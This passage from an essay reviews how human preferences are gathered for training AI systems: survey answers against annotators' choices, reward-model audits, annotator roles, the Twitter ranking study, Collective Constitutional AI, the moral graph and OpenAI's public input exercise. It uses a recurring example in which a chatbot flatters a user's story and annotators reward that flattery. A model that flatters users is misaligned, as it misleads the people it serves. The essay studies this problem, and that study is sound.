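The first result is indistinguishable from an even split. The other three show that the models could write better or worse on these tasks, that the judges could tell the difference, and that a promised outcome could affect the quality of the writing. A coherent set of survey answers therefore isn't enough to predict effort.

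A model's survey answers may predict some of its behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advising someone where to donate is much closer to ranking outcomes than translating a text is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used answers to preference questions to predict what models would do in the last round of economic games, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

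### Scoring answers with a reward model

Auditing a reward model instead avoids some of these problems. A reward model only scores text, so it cannot refuse, argue for both sides or give an answer that fits none of the options. Yang gives this as a reason for auditing reward models. Scoring each answer separately should also avoid a preference for the first option or the letter A.

An answer's score may still depend on how complete or natural it sounds, or on how common its words are. A bare "somewhat worried", for example, is an odd chatbot response. Yang checked one survey question and noticed no major sensitivity to the prompt, but used a single format in the main experiments and lists this as a limitation. The arbitrary scale of the scores also remains a problem.

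A reward model's score for a survey answer also doesn't show what it will reward in training, where it scores whole responses. It could score "immigration is good" above "immigration is bad" and still score a well-organised essay against immigration above a rambling one in favour.

### What can survive a change of format

Defenders of multiple-choice tests can point out that a model's general leaning may stay the same even when its exact position changes. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the Political Compass for this reason, citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on a range of political tests. Röttger and colleagues' own results lend this some support, because both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

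Averaging over more wordings also helps, up to a point. If each wording shifts a model's score at random by about one point, the average of ten wordings will be off by only about 0.3. But averaging more multiple-choice wordings cannot reveal or remove a shift that they all share. When Röttger and colleagues switched from multiple choice to written opinions, about two thirds of the changed answers on economic questions moved to the right.

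Agreement between rankings has the same weakness. Yang's reward models ranked demographic groups in a similar order, but near-random answers could explain that. A ranking is more convincing if it also holds when tested in a format with different flaws.

Khan and colleagues don't regard audits as fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, so that nobody can pick the format with the most striking result, and that other researchers try to disprove the findings. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble a particular use, many variations of each prompt, and conclusions limited to the use tested.

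In such an audit of a writing assistant, researchers might request leaflets for and against a city-centre car ban, in many wordings and from users who describe themselves differently. They would count refusals and balanced replies as results instead of discarding them. They could also have the assistant's reward model score pairs of complete leaflets that take different positions but match in length, style and quality. If the same side scored higher in both the leaflets and bare survey answers, the survey would have predicted something about training. If not, the leaflet scores would be the better guide to what the assistant learns to write.

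## Whether statements or choices should guide training

Even if researchers could measure annotators' statements and choices perfectly, developers would still have to decide which to follow when the two conflict. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether his short story is ready to send to publishers. Response A says the plot works but the dialogue needs another draft. Response B says the story is wonderful and he should send it today. An annotator who said in a survey that honesty matters most in an AI picks B.

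The usual argument for training on her pick has three premises:

1. A model should do what people prefer.
2. People's choices show what they prefer, apart from some random error.
3. A single score can represent those preferences.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this kind of approach "preferentist" and argue that none of the premises holds in general. But the argument for training on her survey answer also assumes that a model should act on people's values, that people know their values and report them truthfully, and that their reports are precise enough to decide between two responses. Experiments can test the last two premises of each argument, but not the first, which is a moral claim about what a model should serve.

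### Three roles for annotators

How much weight an annotator's pick deserves depends partly on why the developer asked for it. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In the first, annotators extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. In the second, they give evidence about a fact or about what some community thinks. In the third, they have some authority to decide how the system behaves, because as a group they represent the public.

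| Role | Whom to hire | A question that suits the role | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Somebody is mistaken |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided |
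| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to write this? | The group needs a fair way to settle it |

If the annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgement, neither her pick nor her survey answer matters in its own right. If the designers' guidelines put honesty first, picking B was a mistake and the designers can overrule it. If they wanted the chatbot to encourage beginners, she was right to pick B, whatever she said in the survey.

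If she is giving evidence about the story, her pick is as reliable as her knowledge of fiction. The developer learns nothing about the dialogue from her views on honesty, but those views do suggest that the conflict may not be real, since someone who values honesty might pick B because she thinks the story is wonderful. If the developer wants evidence about a community, both her answers are useful, her pick as a sign of what people like when they see two responses side by side and her survey answer as a sign of what they would endorse as a rule.

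Under the authority role, the developer has to ask which of her answers, if either, was a decision about how the chatbot should behave, rather than use whichever it likes better. Probably neither was, since one came from a survey about what matters in an AI and the other from a paid task that asked which response was better. The developer would need to show her the conflict, explain how it will use her answer, and ask again. She would also need to be part of a representative group, since Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority.

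Real projects often leave the annotator's role unclear. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". Anthropic's researchers let the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as asking for evidence. But InstructGPT's instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" didn't specify whether contractors should apply the company's standards, their own or the community's. That ambiguity alone could produce a gap between statements and choices, if an annotator gives her own views in a survey but applies the company's standards when she compares responses.

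Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role in each. In the example, people who know fiction could give evidence on whether the dialogue is weak. The designers could decide how gently the chatbot should say so, because a company has a legitimate interest in its product's style. Whether a chatbot should volunteer bad news at all is more contested, and either the designers or a representative group could decide. With separate questions, the developer might learn that the annotator picked B only because A sounded cold. Coyne acknowledges that somebody would still have to weigh honesty against warmth. The developer would have to choose the annotators' role in that decision too.

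### The case for choices

"Honesty matters most" is vague until somebody applies it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, show that "honesty" can mean several values, such as admitting the limits of one's evidence, taking care not to mislead the listener, or speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. They also list statements that an earlier project presented as the public's shared values for a chatbot, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

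People can call many attributes important without giving any of them up, and many PRISM participants rated nearly every attribute as important. An annotator choosing between two responses has to reject one, so when both are attractive, her choice at least shows which she would give up. Such choices let Buyl and colleagues infer an order of priority among principles that had no written order.

People may also claim to value honesty more than they do, because it is admirable to value. The wish to look good affects choices less, though they are not immune, since annotators know that somebody will use them. In the lottery experiment, people's earlier choices also predicted their later ones slightly better than their written instructions did.

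But a defender of choices needs a moral argument that a model should give people what they pick, and the most plausible one is that overriding their choices is paternalistic. The annotator read both responses and preferred B. A developer who sets this aside because the annotator "really" values honesty replaces her judgement of two actual texts with the developer's own interpretation of one word.

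### Choices made on impulse

The annotator may have picked B because praise is pleasant to read, or because she was in a hurry and B was shorter. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that learns from such behaviour to a well-meaning party host. When a guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, the host concludes that the guest wants more and refills it.

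One model of social media use divides the user into two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Each post has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next post. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Once the reflective self wants to leave, the user still sees another p/(1 − p) posts on average.

Suppose a user benefits from an average of five posts per visit. Each of those is worth 2 points to her, and every post she sees, wanted or not, takes 1 point of time.

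| Posts that appeal to impulse | Average posts seen | Net benefit of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 14 | −4 |

A company that measured only how much she viewed would think its product was improving with each row. At 90%, a user who could foresee the result would stop visiting. In the model, this is why some heavy users suddenly quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that companies can sometimes rely on behaviour, just as a host can safely refill a salad bowl that guests have emptied. They assume, without arguing for it, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. Comparing two responses for pay is more deliberate than scrolling, so their model applies better to thumbs-up ratings and time spent chatting than to most annotation.

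### True preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to favour reflection over observed choices. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he argued that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for her. But he meant her "true preferences", those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The preferences her behaviour shows may rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion.

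This doesn't mean the annotator's survey answer should take priority over her choice. Harsanyi's later *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed ones, and he treated both what people say and what they do as evidence of the actual ones. A careless answer that "honesty matters most" may be no closer to her true preference than a careless choice. To get closer, the developer could tell her that 30 publishers have already rejected the story because of its dialogue, give her time to think, and ask her again.

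Deciding which corrections to make to people's preferences is difficult. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that any method of correcting preferences depends on value judgements that the preferences themselves don't supply, such as which states of mind count as distorted. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* objects that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences should have led him to conclude that happiness is what ultimately matters. On that view, the developer should ask which response would leave the writer happier in the long run.

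Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values can change without anyone having made a mistake. Someone may deliberately learn to appreciate an art form or take up a new way of life. Their later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than their earlier ones, so a developer can't use Harsanyi's test to decide which to follow.

### Judging against a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think both sides of the dispute treat preferences as more basic than they are, because people construct preferences from reasons and values. One annotator might choose a response that praises a beginner's work because she enjoys praise, and another because she thinks early criticism makes beginners give up. If the next user asks whether his parachute is packed correctly, the second annotator's reason no longer applies, but a model trained only on the ranking can't take that into account.

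People may also have no ranking to reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one with no political freedom. She may judge neither country better without judging them equally good. If an annotator must pick between two such options, reward model training counts the pick as a preference.

They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade time against comfort. But they argue that most annotators are judging which response better meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than reporting what they want as users. Developers should therefore aim for the standards of a good assistant, agreed by the people it affects, and use annotators' judgements to teach a model what those standards mean. In the example, developers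 could ask the annotator which response a good assistant would give, and she might well choose A.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism and adds that even pluralist training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. The dispute over evidence also applies to the proposal to use standards. People can put a standard into words, which will be vague, or convey it through judgements of particular cases, which will be noisy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they have no definitive list of standards for an assistant and that society will have to decide.

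Written principles have one clear advantage over choices as a guide for training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read a written principle and argue about it, which is hard to do with thousands of choices by crowdworkers.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Social media offers a direct test of what happens when a company follows its users' behaviour. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each person, ranked by predicted engagement such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed people both sets in random order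 and asked about each tweet.

The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about their opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
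| Whether readers wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments found that the engagement ranking kept people on the site longer. Yet people were barely more likely to say they wanted the tweets it selected than the chronological ones, and they liked the political tweets it selected less.

Milli and colleagues then built a third ranking of each person's roughly 20 tweets, with those the person most wanted to see at the top. Its top ten tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than those in the engagement ranking. They also contained less political hostility, but almost all of the reduction was in hostility towards the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common in both rankings, and the third ranking had fewer tweets from that side. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore show them fewer tweets from their opponents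 but still many attacks on those opponents.

This part of the study was exploratory. Each person had only about 20 tweets to rank, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. It worked because the researchers added a value of their own, not because they measured users' wishes more accurately. In an earlier study of Facebook, ranking by stated preference had the opposite effect for race and religion, reducing people's exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be less of an impulse and more of a considered preference.

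The experiment also supports annotation more than it might seem to, because its "stated preferences" were answers about particular tweets, much like an annotator's rating of a particular response. Inferences from clicks and lingering did badly. Nobody in the study ranked tweets by general statements such as "I value civility", so the results don't show that such statements would do better than ratings.

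### Collective Constitutional AI

Some developers have tried to train models on what the public says. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, though it excluded people who had never come across generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements on the platform Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable statements, leaving 275.

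An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second. A statement with 95% support in the first and 60% in the second gets more votes than one with 80% in both, but has a lower consensus score (0.57 against 0.64). The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group. This protects the smaller group as a whole, but not a minority spread across both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

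Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The two sets shared about half their ideas, but the public's had more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The models did equally well in tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

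Oddly, the model trained on the public's principles matched the public's political opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model scored lower on the opinion audit for doing what people had asked of it, as in the earlier example of the car ban.

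Training on stated values still involves choices. The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction to choose, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model then used these principles to choose between pairs of responses, and its choices became preference data. That model's interpretation of "respectful" therefore affects the result as much as the public's vote does. Both trained models also learned helpfulness from the same set of human choices.

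The conflict between honesty and flattery also returns, because the public asked for both honest and friendly answers. In this method, the judge normally applies one principle at a time, picked at random. It might pick response A as the more honest reply to the writer and response B as the friendlier one. If both principles come up equally often, the two responses get the same score. If the list contains two principles about friendliness and one about honesty, B wins two thirds of the comparisons and scores 0.69 higher. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements to avoid this accidental weighting, but they left trade-offs between principles to the model and say that these need much more human input.

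They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get more precise statements by interviewing people. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and gave them a choice of three scenarios. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do. Another was about a boy who won't do his homework, and the third was about the weapons used in the January 6 riot.

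GPT-4 asked each participant what a chatbot should consider when it answers. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It then listed those things on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card. For example, one card on honesty includes chances to acknowledge the limits of one's own knowledge. A judge could look for that in a response much more easily than for "honesty".

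To rank the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants voted on whether each person had become wiser. One value counts as wiser than another if it clarifies what mattered about the other or balances it with something else that matters. When most voters agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. This "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used for web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value.

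About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, and participants rated the process higher on questions about legitimacy than other people rated Polis. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed the value "informed autonomy", which rose towards the top as more people voted, even though no one had named these women as experts.

The agreement about wisdom is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had GPT-4 write stories that made each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a persuasive story could sway the vote. A fairer test would include stories in which the same person moves in the opposite direction.

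Here people's choices shape the statements, since the interviews ask about past decisions and the votes compare two values. The 2024 paper doesn't train a model on the graph, but it explains how a developer could. Annotators or an AI judge would rate how well each response fits the highest-ranked value for the situation, and their ratings would again be preference data. The question would be narrower than "which is better?", and anyone could trace the value behind it to the people who proposed it. But if an annotator rates the flattering response higher even with the honesty card in front of her, the developer will again face a conflict between a stated value and a choice.

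### OpenAI's public input exercise

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process that starts from choices and works towards statements. The company wanted to improve its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They also explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria.

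A version of GPT-5 ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a model suggested changes to the text and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how people want a model to treat an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

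The 80% figure depends on how the AI judge interprets the rules. OpenAI notes that the judge had already learned from human preference data, which probably affects its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from those preferences rather than the wording of the Model Spec.

In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about what people want, and OpenAI kept the authority to decide. There are good reasons for this; for example, participants judged single responses and had no way to consider whether a permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. Coyne warns against describing annotators as having authority when the designers keep the final say, because this makes the company seem less responsible for the result.

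Collecting reasons along with rankings makes conflicts between the two easier to find. If people ranked the flattering reply to the writer first but explained that a chatbot should be truthful, a researcher would notice. The researcher still couldn't tell whether to write a rule favouring encouragement or candour without asking those people which they meant. OpenAI did not take its proposed rules back to the participants.
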